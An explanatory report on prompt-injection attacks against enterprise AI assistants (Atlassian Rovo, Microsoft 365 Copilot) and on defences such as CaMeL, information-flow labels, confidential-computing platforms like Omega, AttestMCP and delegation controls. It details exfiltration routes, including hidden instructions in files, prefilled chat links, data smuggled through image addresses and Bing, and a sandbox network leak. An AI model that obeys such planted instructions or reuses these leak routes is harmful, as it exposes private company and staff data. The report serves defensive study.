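
**Rovo**, Atlassian's assistant, works across Jira, which tracks a company's tasks, and Confluence, which holds its internal documents. Two security firms found different ways to attack it.

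PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack in which a user uploads a document with hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Without asking for approval, Rovo searches Jira and Confluence, adds what it finds to the attacker's web address and opens the resulting address. A user who returns to the chat later sees only the suggested ticket updates. The attack worked even when the company had switched off web search, because that setting didn't disable the tool that opens web addresses.

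PromptArmor calls this a zero-click attack. The Hacker News (2026) reasonably disagrees, because the victim has to upload the file and make a request. PromptArmor reported the problem on 23 May 2026 and published on 5 August, after what it described as more than two months without a substantive reply.

Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes the other route, a link that opened Rovo with the attacker's instructions already in the chat. The user only had to click the link once, and Rovo gave no warning that the text had come from outside. The tester extracted a private key from a Confluence page. Atlassian fixed the flaw on its servers and paid a $6,000 bounty, but neither firm's report shows whether the fix also blocked the file route.

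Varonis stresses that customers can't fully uninstall Rovo, while The Hacker News points out that administrators can block it for particular apps. However, Rovo's chat and search stay available on a site as long as any Jira app there still has Rovo enabled.

**ReLeak.** Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the team behind EchoLeak went back to Copilot. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, announced three new attack chains on 3 December. They also begin with an email that the victim doesn't have to open. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes three exits:

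- Copilot put private information into an image address, and Bing fetched the address.
- Copilot created an Office or PDF file containing such an address, and Microsoft's background systems opened it.
- Copilot ran Python code that sent the information straight to an outside server.

The background systems could send the data after the chat had ended, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*. The Python route worked even though Microsoft stated in its documentation that the code sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft closed the Python route on 17 September but left the other two open until mid-November, more than 80 days after Cato reported them.

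Fadilpašić (2026) covered ReLeak in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, under a headline about a campaign to steal data from victims. Cato's researchers built the attacks, and Cato knows of no affected customers.

These assurances differ in strength. Microsoft runs Copilot, so it can check its own records for signs of EchoLeak. Cato can't search those records for ReLeak, and the two Rovo reports simply contain no evidence of criminal use. An attack that leaves no trace in the user's chat would be easy to miss. Most of these firms also sell products against such attacks, so they have a reason to emphasise the danger, although the vendors' fixes confirm that most of the flaws were real.

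### Limiting where data can go

The bank could limit the harm a deceived agent can do instead of trying to recognise malicious text. The simplest way is to restrict outgoing traffic to addresses on the tool gateway's approved list.

Lists of approved destinations fail when an approved service passes data on. The list of approved image domains that Ravia published in 2025 included Bing, and two attacks in 2026, ReLeak and SearchLeak, sent data out through Bing. In SearchLeak, an attack by Varonis, data stolen from Copilot left through Bing's image search, according to SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise*. Microsoft has fixed both flaws. Varonis concludes that blocking one route doesn't remove the risk, because attackers look for the next trusted service that can carry data out.

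The bank therefore has to account for everything that can cause a request to leave, including images in answers, link previews, files that another system will process, and shared calendars. An administrator can easily miss one. Someone who switched off "web search" in Rovo, for example, could reasonably have believed that Rovo could no longer contact outside websites.

A stricter rule would let the agent open only addresses that it found in full, not ones it put together itself. This would have stopped PromptArmor's attack, since the stolen tickets were part of the address. The rule would still allow small leaks. An invoice could contain 1,000 links, numbered from 0 to 999, and an instruction to open the one that matches the approver's employee number. The supplier would then learn "114" even though the agent had copied the address exactly. One such choice reveals at most about 10 bits ($\log_2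 1000$), which is far less than a whole document but enough for this secret.

The bank also has to put some real correspondents on the list. Tarn Freight is a supplier, so the agent may have a good reason to write to it about an invoice. But a list that allows the agent to send Tarn Freight a question about a missing invoice number also allows it to send a copy of the complaint letter.

The bank could instead reduce what the agent can reach. Varonis advises customers to keep legal, human resources and finance files away from the assistant, and to disconnect apps that nobody uses. That suits a general office assistant, but the bank's compliance agent exists to search those files. The bank could split the work between one agent that reads invoices but can't access staff records and another that searches staff records but reads nothing from outside, though the attack would become possible again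 if the first agent passed free text to the second.

Human approval has a similar limit. A compliance officer who sees the recipient and the full message will probably block an email containing the complaint letter, but may stop reading the messages when there are 60 to approve each day.

### Separating the plan from the documents

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that stops untrusted text from choosing an agent's actions. It uses two models. The planner receives the user's request but none of the retrieved documents, and writes a short program to carry out the request. The reader receives the documents but has no tools, and can only fill in values the program needs.

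Suppose an officer asks, "Who approved the latest payment to Tarn Freight? Send the answer to the head of compliance." The planner might write this program:

1. Search the records for the latest payment to Tarn Freight and store the result as `payment`.
2. Have the reader find the approver's employee number in `payment` and store it as `approver`.
3. Send `approver` to the head of compliance.

An ordinary interpreter runs these three steps, and the retrieved text can't add a fourth. If the text contains an instruction to email the staff records to Tarn Freight, only the reader receives it. The reader can't send email, and its output goes into `approver`, which has to be an employee number.

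The attacker can still corrupt a value. Planted text could make the reader return 131 instead of 114, and the program would then deliver a false answer to the right person. Values are also dangerous when they determine where something goes. If the officer says, "Send a summary to the contact named on the invoice," the plan takes the recipient's address from the supplier's document. Separating the models keeps the list of steps intact but doesn't make each step safe, so CaMeL also tracks where every value came from and who may see it.

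### Labels that follow the data

This kind of tracking is called information-flow control. Each piece of data $v$ has a set of permitted readers, $R(v)$, and a trust label, $T(v)$, which is 1 if only trusted sources influenced it and 0 otherwise. When the agent uses $a$ and $b$ to produce $c$, the labels combine:

$$R(c) = R(a) \cap R(b), \qquad T(c) = \min\left(T(a),\ T(b)\right)$$

The result can go only to people who may read both inputs, and it is untrusted if either input is untrusted. Before each tool call, a conventional program checks the labels against the bank's rules. It might allow a message to person $u$ only if $u$ is in $R(c)$, and a payment only if the account number's trust label is 1.

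Suppose Tarn Freight and the finance and compliance departments are all allowed to read the invoice. Only finance and compliance may read the payment record, and only compliance may read the register of outside interests.

| Message | Sources | Permitted readers | Sent to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query about the invoice number | Invoice | Tarn Freight, finance, compliance | Tarn Freight | Allowed |
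| Employee 114's 30 percent holding | Register | Compliance | Tarn Freight | Blocked |
| Report on the conflict of interest | Payment record, register | Compliance | Head of compliance | Allowed |
| Confirmation that the bank has paid | Payment record | Finance, compliance | Tarn Freight | Blocked |

The second row is the theft, and the check stops it without examining the invoice's wording. More persuasive wording would not help the attacker, because the label on the register would stay the same. The check is wrong to block the last row, since Tarn Freight may know about its own payment. Someone at the bank has to write an exception that releases the date and amount of a payment to the company that received it. Each exception could leak data, so the bank should keep them narrow.

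Labels become too strict if the agent keeps everything in one working memory. Once the agent has read the register, any later message could contain something from it, so the system has to treat all later messages as readable only by compliance. The agent could not even ask Tarn Freight about an invoice number.

FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), is designed to address this problem. It lets the agent store a tool's result in a variable without reading it. The agent sees only the variable's name, so the label on the agent's working memory doesn't change. The agent can pass the variable to another tool, or have an isolated model answer a narrow question about the contents. If the agent opens the variable, its working memory takes on the label of the contents, and the system blocks any later action not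 allowed under the new label. Unlike CaMeL's planner, an agent using FIDES chooses its steps one at a time, so it can react to what a search returns.

Labels also have to cover decisions. Suppose the program sends "All clear" to Tarn Freight if employee 114 has no outside interests, and sends nothing otherwise. The message contains no private data, but the supplier can learn about the employee's outside interests from whether it arrives. CaMeL's strict mode passes a condition's label to the steps that depend on it, which closes more leaks but also blocks more legitimate work.

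These systems would probably have stopped EchoLeak, whatever format the link had, if they treated loading an image as sending the image's address to an outsider. For the calendar flaw, they would also have to check who can see a new event. ReLeak's generated files are harder to handle because the label would have to stay on the file after Copilot saved it, and the background system that opened the link would have to enforce the label. If that system belonged to another team or company, it might not do so.

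### What the protection costs

AgentDojo, a common test for such defences, has 97 tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and workplace chat accounts, along with injected instructions meant to divert the agent. Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens, which would matter to a bank that pays for confidential GPUs.

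Tasks are most likely to fail when the next step depends on the contents of a document. For example, an officer might ask the agent to follow the bank's procedure for connected companies. CaMeL's planner can't read the procedure, so it can't write the steps. The bank could let the planner read a small set of documents that only authorised staff can edit, but a mistake in that set would then affect the plan directly.

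On the same test, Costa and colleagues found that hiding results in variables let an agent complete a wider range of tasks securely. This matters more for agents that search repeatedly, because they often don't know the second query until they have seen the first result.

The same separation reduces performance much more for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies it to them by having the planner write the whole plan, with branches for different situations, before the agent sees any screen that an attacker could influence. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary desktop tasks, this kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models. An attacker could also change what appeared on the screen to push the agent into the wrong branch. The planner would still have approved every step, but a step could be wrong for the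 situation.

These figures come from older models. Newer models probably write better plans, which would reduce the loss, but they still can't base a plan on a document they aren't allowed to read. The bank should measure the loss on its own tasks. Its agent may lose less than a general assistant would, because it mostly searches a few known databases and reports to a few known people.

The word "provable" in this research refers to the rules the system enforces. If the bank mistakenly labels the complaint letter as readable by all suppliers, the system will let the agent send it to any of them. The guarantee also assumes that the interpreter and the label checker work correctly, so the bank would want to run both inside the attested boundary.

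### Detectors and model training

Detectors and training are easier to adopt because they don't restrict how the agent plans, and they don't require the bank to label its files or decide who may receive which data. A detector reads each document before the model does and rejects those that seem to contain an attack. Training teaches the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text.

Detectors often catch familiar attacks but do much worse against attackers who keep rewording their prompts until one gets through. Microsoft's classifier missed EchoLeak in 2025 and ReLeak in 2026, and Google's detection model missed the calendar invitation. These cases show that a company with a detector can still lose everything its assistant can reach, though they don't show how many attacks the detectors stopped, since researchers publish the ones that worked. Cato's team used AI agents to write and test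 the malicious prompts for ReLeak, and an attacker could automate the same work. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the team as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

Training reduces the chance that any one attempt succeeds, and attackers respond by making more attempts. Suppose a well-trained model follows only 1 percent of hidden instructions. If a supplier plants 100 differently worded ones and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is

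$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

Real attempts are not independent. A model that resists one wording may resist similar ones, but an attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than independent attempts would. A 1 percent success rate for attacks might be acceptable for an assistant that can only suggest edits to a document, but it is too high for an agent that can email staff records to a supplier.

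Training helps with harm that labels can't prevent. If a hidden instruction makes the agent leave employee 114 out of a report to the head of compliance, the label check won't block the report, because no data goes to the wrong person. The bank has to rely on the model to ignore the instruction, or on an officer to check the report against the records.

To prevent the theft itself, the bank should focus on the gateway, starting with the few actions that could do the most damage. It could block messages to outsiders that draw on the complaint files or the register, and leave searches and internal reports mostly unrestricted. A blocked message would also help the bank detect the attack, because the log would show that the agent had read Tarn Freight's invoice just before trying to send the letter.

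## Platforms that run whole agents inside protected hardware

The gateway that blocks a theft has to run where neither the agent nor the host operator can change it. The bank could run each agent and its gateway in a separate confidential virtual machine. This works for one agent, but it becomes slow and expensive when each compliance officer has several agents that start helper agents.

### The cost of one virtual machine per agent

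*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) measured this simple design on a server with AMD SEV-SNP. A confidential virtual machine took about 18 seconds to start, compared with about 6.5 seconds for an ordinary one. If the bank's agent started ten helpers one after another, the officer would wait about three minutes before the last one began work. AMD's technology also limits a server to roughly 500 confidential virtual machines.

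Messages between agents are also slow. Two confidential virtual machines cannot share private memory, so the sender has to encrypt each message and copy it into memory that the host can read. The receiver then copies it out and decrypts it.

Bodea and colleagues also simulated 10,000 agents handling about a million requests on 64 servers. With one confidential virtual machine per agent, the median scheduling delay was 1.8 seconds, and 1 percent of delays exceeded 38 seconds.

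### How Omega separates agents inside one machine

Bodea and colleagues propose Omega, a system that puts many agents into one confidential virtual machine and keeps them separate. It relies on an AMD feature that divides the machine into privilege levels. Code at a less privileged level cannot read the memory of a more privileged one.

| Privilege level | What runs there | Its job |
|---|---|---|
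| 0 (highest) | A small monitor | Measures the other software as it loads and sets each level's permissions |
| 1 | The trusted runtime, including an orchestrator | Starts agents, checks their actions, and handles storage and the GPU |
| 2 (lowest) | The agents and the model server | Each runs in its own sandbox, without direct access to the network or disk |

An agent must send a request to the runtime to call a tool, save a note or write to another agent. The runtime also attests a confidential GPU and encrypts all traffic to it. One model server on that GPU handles requests from all the agents, which can never access the model's weights.

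A new agent in Omega starts in about 0.1 seconds because the operating system is already running. Agents in the same machine exchange messages through shared memory, which was up to 7.4 times faster than exchanging them between separate confidential virtual machines. These measurements do not support the speedup of more than ten times claimed in the paper's introduction. Omega also used about a tenth of the memory.

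The drawback is that the agents all depend on the same runtime to keep them apart. They all run at level 2, so the privilege levels do not separate them. Instead, the runtime controls which memory each agent can reach. The runtime uses Linux, which is a large amount of code, and a serious flaw in it could expose every agent in the machine.

### Measuring only what changed

A bank that wants to trust an answer needs evidence about the platform, the GPU, the model, the agent's code and the policy in force. Measuring everything again for each question would take too long. Omega's "differential attestation" reuses the measurements of parts that have not changed and measures only the rest.

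| Part | Time to attest | When Omega has to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | 8.3 seconds | When the user first connects |
| Model | 15.6 seconds | When Omega loads a model |
| Agent | 1.6 seconds | When Omega loads an agent |
| Question and answer | About 0.2 seconds | For every request |

For $n$ requests to the same agent, full attestation would take about $25.7n$ seconds and differential attestation about $25.5 + 0.2n$. For 100 requests, that is 43 minutes compared with 46 seconds.

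Bodea and colleagues checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on cryptographic protocols. They proved that if a user's checks succeed, a genuine Omega instance computed the answer and no attacker on the network knows it. The proof assumes that the hardware's attestation works, so it doesn't cover an attacker who has stolen a signing key, as in TEE.fail.

A saved measurement, like any other, does not cover what the agent reads later, so Omega needs a separate way to control the agent's actions.

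### Checking each action and recording it

Before Omega passes on a tool call or a message to another agent, the orchestrator compares it with a written policy. A simplified rule for the bank's messaging tool might look like this:

```
allow_message :- functionIs("send_message")
                 ∧ isInList(recipient, approved)
                 ∧ le(numCalls("send_message"), 5)
```

This rule allows up to five messages, all to approved recipients. Other rules can restrict which files an agent opens, limit the values it gives a tool, or require a person's approval. The agent cannot change the policy because the check runs at a higher privilege level. Each check took about 40 milliseconds, while the model took 1.67 seconds to produce a response.

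These rules cover the tool, its inputs and the number of calls, but not where the text of a message came from. The bank would therefore want Omega's check to include the information-flow labels described earlier.

Omega records every tool call, message and policy decision in a log and returns the relevant part with the answer. It encrypts each entry and numbers it with a trusted counter, which lets it detect changes and old copies. It uses the same kind of storage for long-term memory, so a host operator could not restore an older version without being detected.

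Regulators might want to see such logs, but Forough and colleagues note that no standard yet defines what evidence companies should provide under the EU's AI Act or its digital resilience rules for financial firms (DORA).

### What the attack tests covered

Bodea and colleagues adapted MCPSecBench, a set of attacks on agents that use tools. They put malicious text into the context of an agent running on GPT OSS 120B and gave the agent 20 ordinary requests in each of five scenarios. They repeated the tests ten times.

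| Attack | Example | Success without a policy | Success with a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft | Email a user's secret keys to a stranger | 99.5% | 0% |
| Repeated action | Buy two guitars instead of one | 90% | 0% |
| Forbidden resource | Open a file the user ruled out | 100% | 0% |
| Misuse of privileges | Display login details | 99.5% | 0% |
| Changed task | Add 1,000 to a payment | 100% | 0%, if the user refuses |

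The last column mostly shows that the policy engine enforces rules correctly. Bodea and colleagues wrote a policy for each attack, already knowing which action to forbid. The bank would have to write its rules before it knew what an attacker would try. Protection against the changed payment depends on a person noticing the wrong amount. Bodea and colleagues also didn't test attacks such as tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains malicious instructions, because they say Omega prevents these attacks by design.

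Even when the policy blocked a harmful action, the agent did not always complete the task. It made the right tool call for 99 percent of requests without malicious text, 71.2 percent with malicious text and the policy off, and 81 percent with malicious text and the policy on. An attacker who cannot steal the bank's records could therefore still stop the agent from doing some of its work.

### Omega's speed and what it leaves out

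On a benchmark of website tasks, Omega took 36 percent longer per step than agents in ordinary containers and 7 percent longer than agents in ordinary virtual machines. The unprotected systems benefited from a faster GPU with its protection off. The figures exclude the time taken to measure Omega's components. The paper's claim that Omega "matches the performance of non-confidential deployments" is therefore overstated, although Omega was 5 to 20 percent faster than running each agent in its own confidential virtual machine.

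A more serious gap is that Bodea and colleagues evaluated the prototype without the privilege levels or the measured start-up. They timed a switch between levels and estimated that the missing overhead would be at most 0.03 percent. That estimate is plausible, but the attack tests don't show whether a compromised agent could break out of its sandbox.

Omega's threat model excludes physical attacks, side channels and denial of service, and assumes that AMD's hardware works as intended. Omega's privilege levels depend on the Reverse Map Table, the record of memory ownership that the Fabricked and Mior attacks corrupted in 2026. On a server without the fixes for those attacks, a malicious host could probably defeat Omega's internal separation as well as its outer boundary.

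### Separate protected machines on a phone

*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) is a design for phones and other devices that run agents locally. It puts the agent, the model and each outside application into separate realms, the protected virtual machines of Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). Each supplier uses attestation to verify its own realm before sending it a secret, such as the model's weights or the agent's instructions.

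AgenTEE has a different purpose from Omega. It assumes that users trust their own phones, and it mainly protects the suppliers from the phone's operating system and from each other. The operating system can still see what the user types. If the bank gave its officers an agent on their phones, AgenTEE could hide the agent's code from the model's supplier, but it would not protect an officer's questions from a compromised phone.

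Its threat model fits some of these suppliers poorly. Abdollahi and colleagues say that malicious users may control the devices, but they exclude physical attacks. Someone who wants to copy a model from their own phone can take the phone apart at home, without getting into a guarded data centre.

No commercial CCA hardware was available, so Abdollahi and colleagues used a research version of CCA on a small computer board. AgenTEE took at most 5.14 percent longer than running the agent and model as ordinary processes. However, a single request took 98 to 485 seconds with the protection on, even with very small models. The tests measured only the exchange between an agent and its model, not calls to outside applications. On a fast phone, messages could take up a larger share of the total time, so the overhead may be higher than 5 percent.

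### Limiting what a protected model reveals

A model inside a TEE can still repeat private data in its answer. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) adds protection against this. Its example is two parties that hold confidential lists of suspicious bank accounts and want to know which kinds of fraud appear on both. A language model can recognise that "account splitting deposits below threshold" and "customer making sub-$10k deposits" describe similar behaviour, whereas a conventional private comparison finds only identical entries.

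In Duddu and He's design, both parties send their lists to a model inside a TEE. They train the model to resist requests to copy private text. A separate monitor reads each answer and rewords any part that still reveals something sensitive. The TEE also issues signed evidence of the operations it performed on each party's data.

To answer a question from a private database, the model reads every record in turn, notes anything relevant, and writes the answer from its notes. Reading every record hides the access pattern from the host but takes longer as the collection grows, so this method would suit a few hundred sensitive files much better than the bank's million passages.

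Duddu and He report negligible leakage, even to attackers who know about the defence, and a loss of less than six percentage points on other tasks. Unlike differential privacy, trained resistance and a monitor set no mathematical limit on what an answer can reveal. The proposal covers private questions and answers, not agents that use tools, so the bank could use it for one step of an agent's work but would still need something like Omega for the rest.

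### Why valid attestations can lead to the wrong action

Suppose a compliance officer at a bank wants to find out whether employee 114 owns part of Tarn Freight without alerting the company. The bank's agent asks a credit-checking agent at another firm for help, and that agent uses a messaging tool.

| Who gives the instruction | Who receives it | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance officer | Bank's agent | Check the public register for any stake employee 114 holds in Tarn Freight. Do not contact the company. |
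| Bank's agent | Credit-checking agent | Find out whether employee 114 owns part of Tarn Freight. |
| Credit-checking agent | Messaging tool | Ask Tarn Freight whether employee 114 is a shareholder. |

The bank's agent attests the credit-checking agent, which attests the tool's server. Every check succeeds and nobody attacks the system. Tarn Freight still receives a message the officer wanted to avoid, because the bank's agent left out a condition when it summarised the task.

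*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the transitive delegation problem. The final tool call carries a valid credential for the program that made it, but is no longer linked to the user's permission. Forough and colleagues write that no standard mechanism proves that the final action stayed within what the user authorised. They add that attestation normally involves one verifier checking one machine, and that nobody has worked out a complete method for combining such checks along a chain.

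One partial solution is to send a signed list of permitted actions along with the task. If $S_i$ is the set of actions allowed at step $i$, each agent may pass on the same permissions or fewer:

$$S_0 \supseteq S_1 \supseteq S_2$$

In the bank's case, $S_0$ would contain only searches of the public register. The messaging tool would reject a request to send a message because that action is not on the list. But someone first has to translate the officer's sentence into $S_0$, and the list may still be too broad. Permission to search the register would also let the credit-checking agent look up employee 131, whom the officer never mentioned.

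*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) tested a prototype that checks who sent each request, where the authority came from and whether anyone has replayed an old message. In a simulated healthcare reimbursement process with four parties, the prototype rejected 14 of 15 attacks. It missed the other because it did not check whether the meaning of the authority had narrowed as agents passed it on. This failure is the most relevant to the bank, because all the signatures in the bank's example would be valid.

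Other designs make it easier to find out afterwards what went wrong. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) proposes having the user sign the original request and linking each agent's task to the one before it, so that an auditor can reconstruct the chain. In *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), a trusted program signs each agent's output along with a record of how the task reached that agent. The bank could use either record to find where the officer's condition disappeared, but only after Tarn Freight had received the message.

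### AttestMCP and the identity of tools

Agents often reach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) identifies three weaknesses in MCP. A tool server can claim any capability without proof. It can also send the model text that looks as if it came from the user. Finally, the model reads the results from all connected servers together, so one malicious server can influence how the model uses the others.

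An evaluation covered 847 attack scenarios on three older models. Attacks succeeded 26.4 percent of the time when agents called the tools directly and 52.8 percent when they used MCP. With five servers connected and one of them malicious, the success rate was 78.3 percent.

The AttestMCP extension requires each server to present a certificate from a recognised authority that lists what the server may do. An authentication code on each message shows which server sent it and that nobody has altered it. Information can pass from one server to another only with the user's permission. These changes reduced the overall attack success rate to 12.4 percent. They added about 8 milliseconds to each message at first, and 2.4 milliseconds once the client had saved the certificate.

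AttestMCP's "attestation" is a certificate, not a hardware report, and does not prove what software the server runs. Forough and colleagues list AttestMCP as backed by a TEE, but also say that connecting it to hardware attestation is still an open problem.

Achieving the 12.4 percent figure may also reduce agents' usefulness more than the paper suggests. In a separate test of attacks that spread between servers, 31.7 percent succeeded when the user was asked about each transfer, and agents completed 87.4 percent of their tasks. Blocking all transfers cut successful attacks to 8.7 percent and completed tasks to 61.8 percent. Maloyan and Namiot say that AttestMCP asks the user by default, yet they report 8.7 percent for it without explaining why this matches the stricter setting. They also assume that users read every request carefully.

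AttestMCP would help the bank reject a fake tool server. It would be less effective against malicious instructions in the supplier's invoice, because a genuine server can deliver such a document. Such attacks still succeeded 18.4 percent of the time.

### CAEC and private shared memory

Two agents in separate protected machines could exchange messages faster if they shared memory that the host could not read. *CAEC* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2025) lets Arm realms share memory this way by changing the trusted firmware.

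1. The firmware gives each realm a unique identity number and includes it in the realm's attestation report. Each owner checks the other's report and passes the number to its own realm.
2. One realm sets aside part of its memory and names the realm that may use it. It can allow reading only, or writing too.
3. The other realm reserves a space of the same size and names the first realm.
4. The firmware connects the two spaces only if both realms have agreed.

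If a dishonest host shuts down an attested realm and starts a malicious one in its place, the new realm gets a different identity number and the firmware refuses it access.

CAEC used up to 209 times fewer processor cycles than encrypting messages and sending them through memory that the host can read. Letting two realms share one copy of a language model also reduced the system's memory use by 16.6 to 44.4 percent. Abdollahi and colleagues consider the same approach infeasible on AMD SEV-SNP without new hardware. Omega avoids that limit by keeping its agents in one virtual machine, but this does not help when the bank and the credit-checking firm each insist on having their own virtual machine.

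CAEC protects a message from the host, but it can't ensure that the message is true.

### BlockA2A and a record that neither company controls

Agents at different companies can communicate through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google introduced in 2025. Each agent publishes a card describing its identity and skills. According to *A2ABreak* (2026), the agent's owner writes this card without outside checks, and signing it is optional. The bank could therefore connect to an agent that merely claims to belong to the credit-checking firm.

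*BlockA2A* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives agents cryptographic identities that do not depend on a central authority. It also anchors records of tasks, inputs and outputs to a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single participant can secretly rewrite. Programs on the ledger can check an agent's permissions and withdraw them if it misbehaves. Most of the important security operations took less than a second.

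A shared ledger would help if the bank and the credit-checking firm disagreed about what one agent had told the other, because each company could alter its own log but not the ledger. But the ledger would preserve a false credit report as reliably as a true one. It might also show other participants how often the bank checks someone's credit, even if it stored only hashes.

Zou, Liu and colleagues describe their work as a position paper under development. Their later system, *InterSAGE* (2026), replaces the blockchain with more general cryptographic methods, partly so that it can work on machines cut off from the internet. For two companies that already have a contract, exchanging signed records would probably be simpler than running a blockchain.

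### Which security goals remain uncovered

Forough and colleagues compare seven systems against nine security goals. Three of the seven protect only single calls to a model. The next table shows their ratings for the other four.

| Security goal | Omega | AttestMCP | CAEC | BlockA2A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the agent's inputs private | Yes | No | No | No |
| Keep the model private | Yes | No | No | No |
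| Run the intended code unaltered | Yes | No | No | No |
| Keep the agent's memory private | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Protect tool calls from tampering | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Confirm who sent a message | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Trace where information came from | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Reject old messages and results | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Resist side channels | Partly | No | No | No |

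None of the seven systems fully covers the last two goals in the table. A host could therefore get around protections that look strong elsewhere in the table by replaying an old approval or inferring a question from memory accesses. Even Omega's partial credit for side-channel resistance seems generous, because Bodea and colleagues exclude such attacks from their threat model.

Only CAEC is marked "yes" for private memory, but it protects memory shared between running realms, not a stored vector index. Forough and colleagues say no deployed confidential computing framework protects long-term vector stores. MemTrust, described earlier, is a research design for protecting them.

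The bank could not cover all nine goals by installing all four systems. Omega runs on AMD's processors and CAEC on Arm's, and AttestMCP and BlockA2A use different identities and certificates. Someone would have to make the systems recognise each other's evidence, and Forough and colleagues found no established framework that does this end to end.

The nine goals also don't cover whether a document is true or whether an action is what the user wanted. Forough and colleagues deliberately made the list narrower than agent safety as a whole. A system could therefore get a "yes" in every row and still send the message to Tarn Freight.
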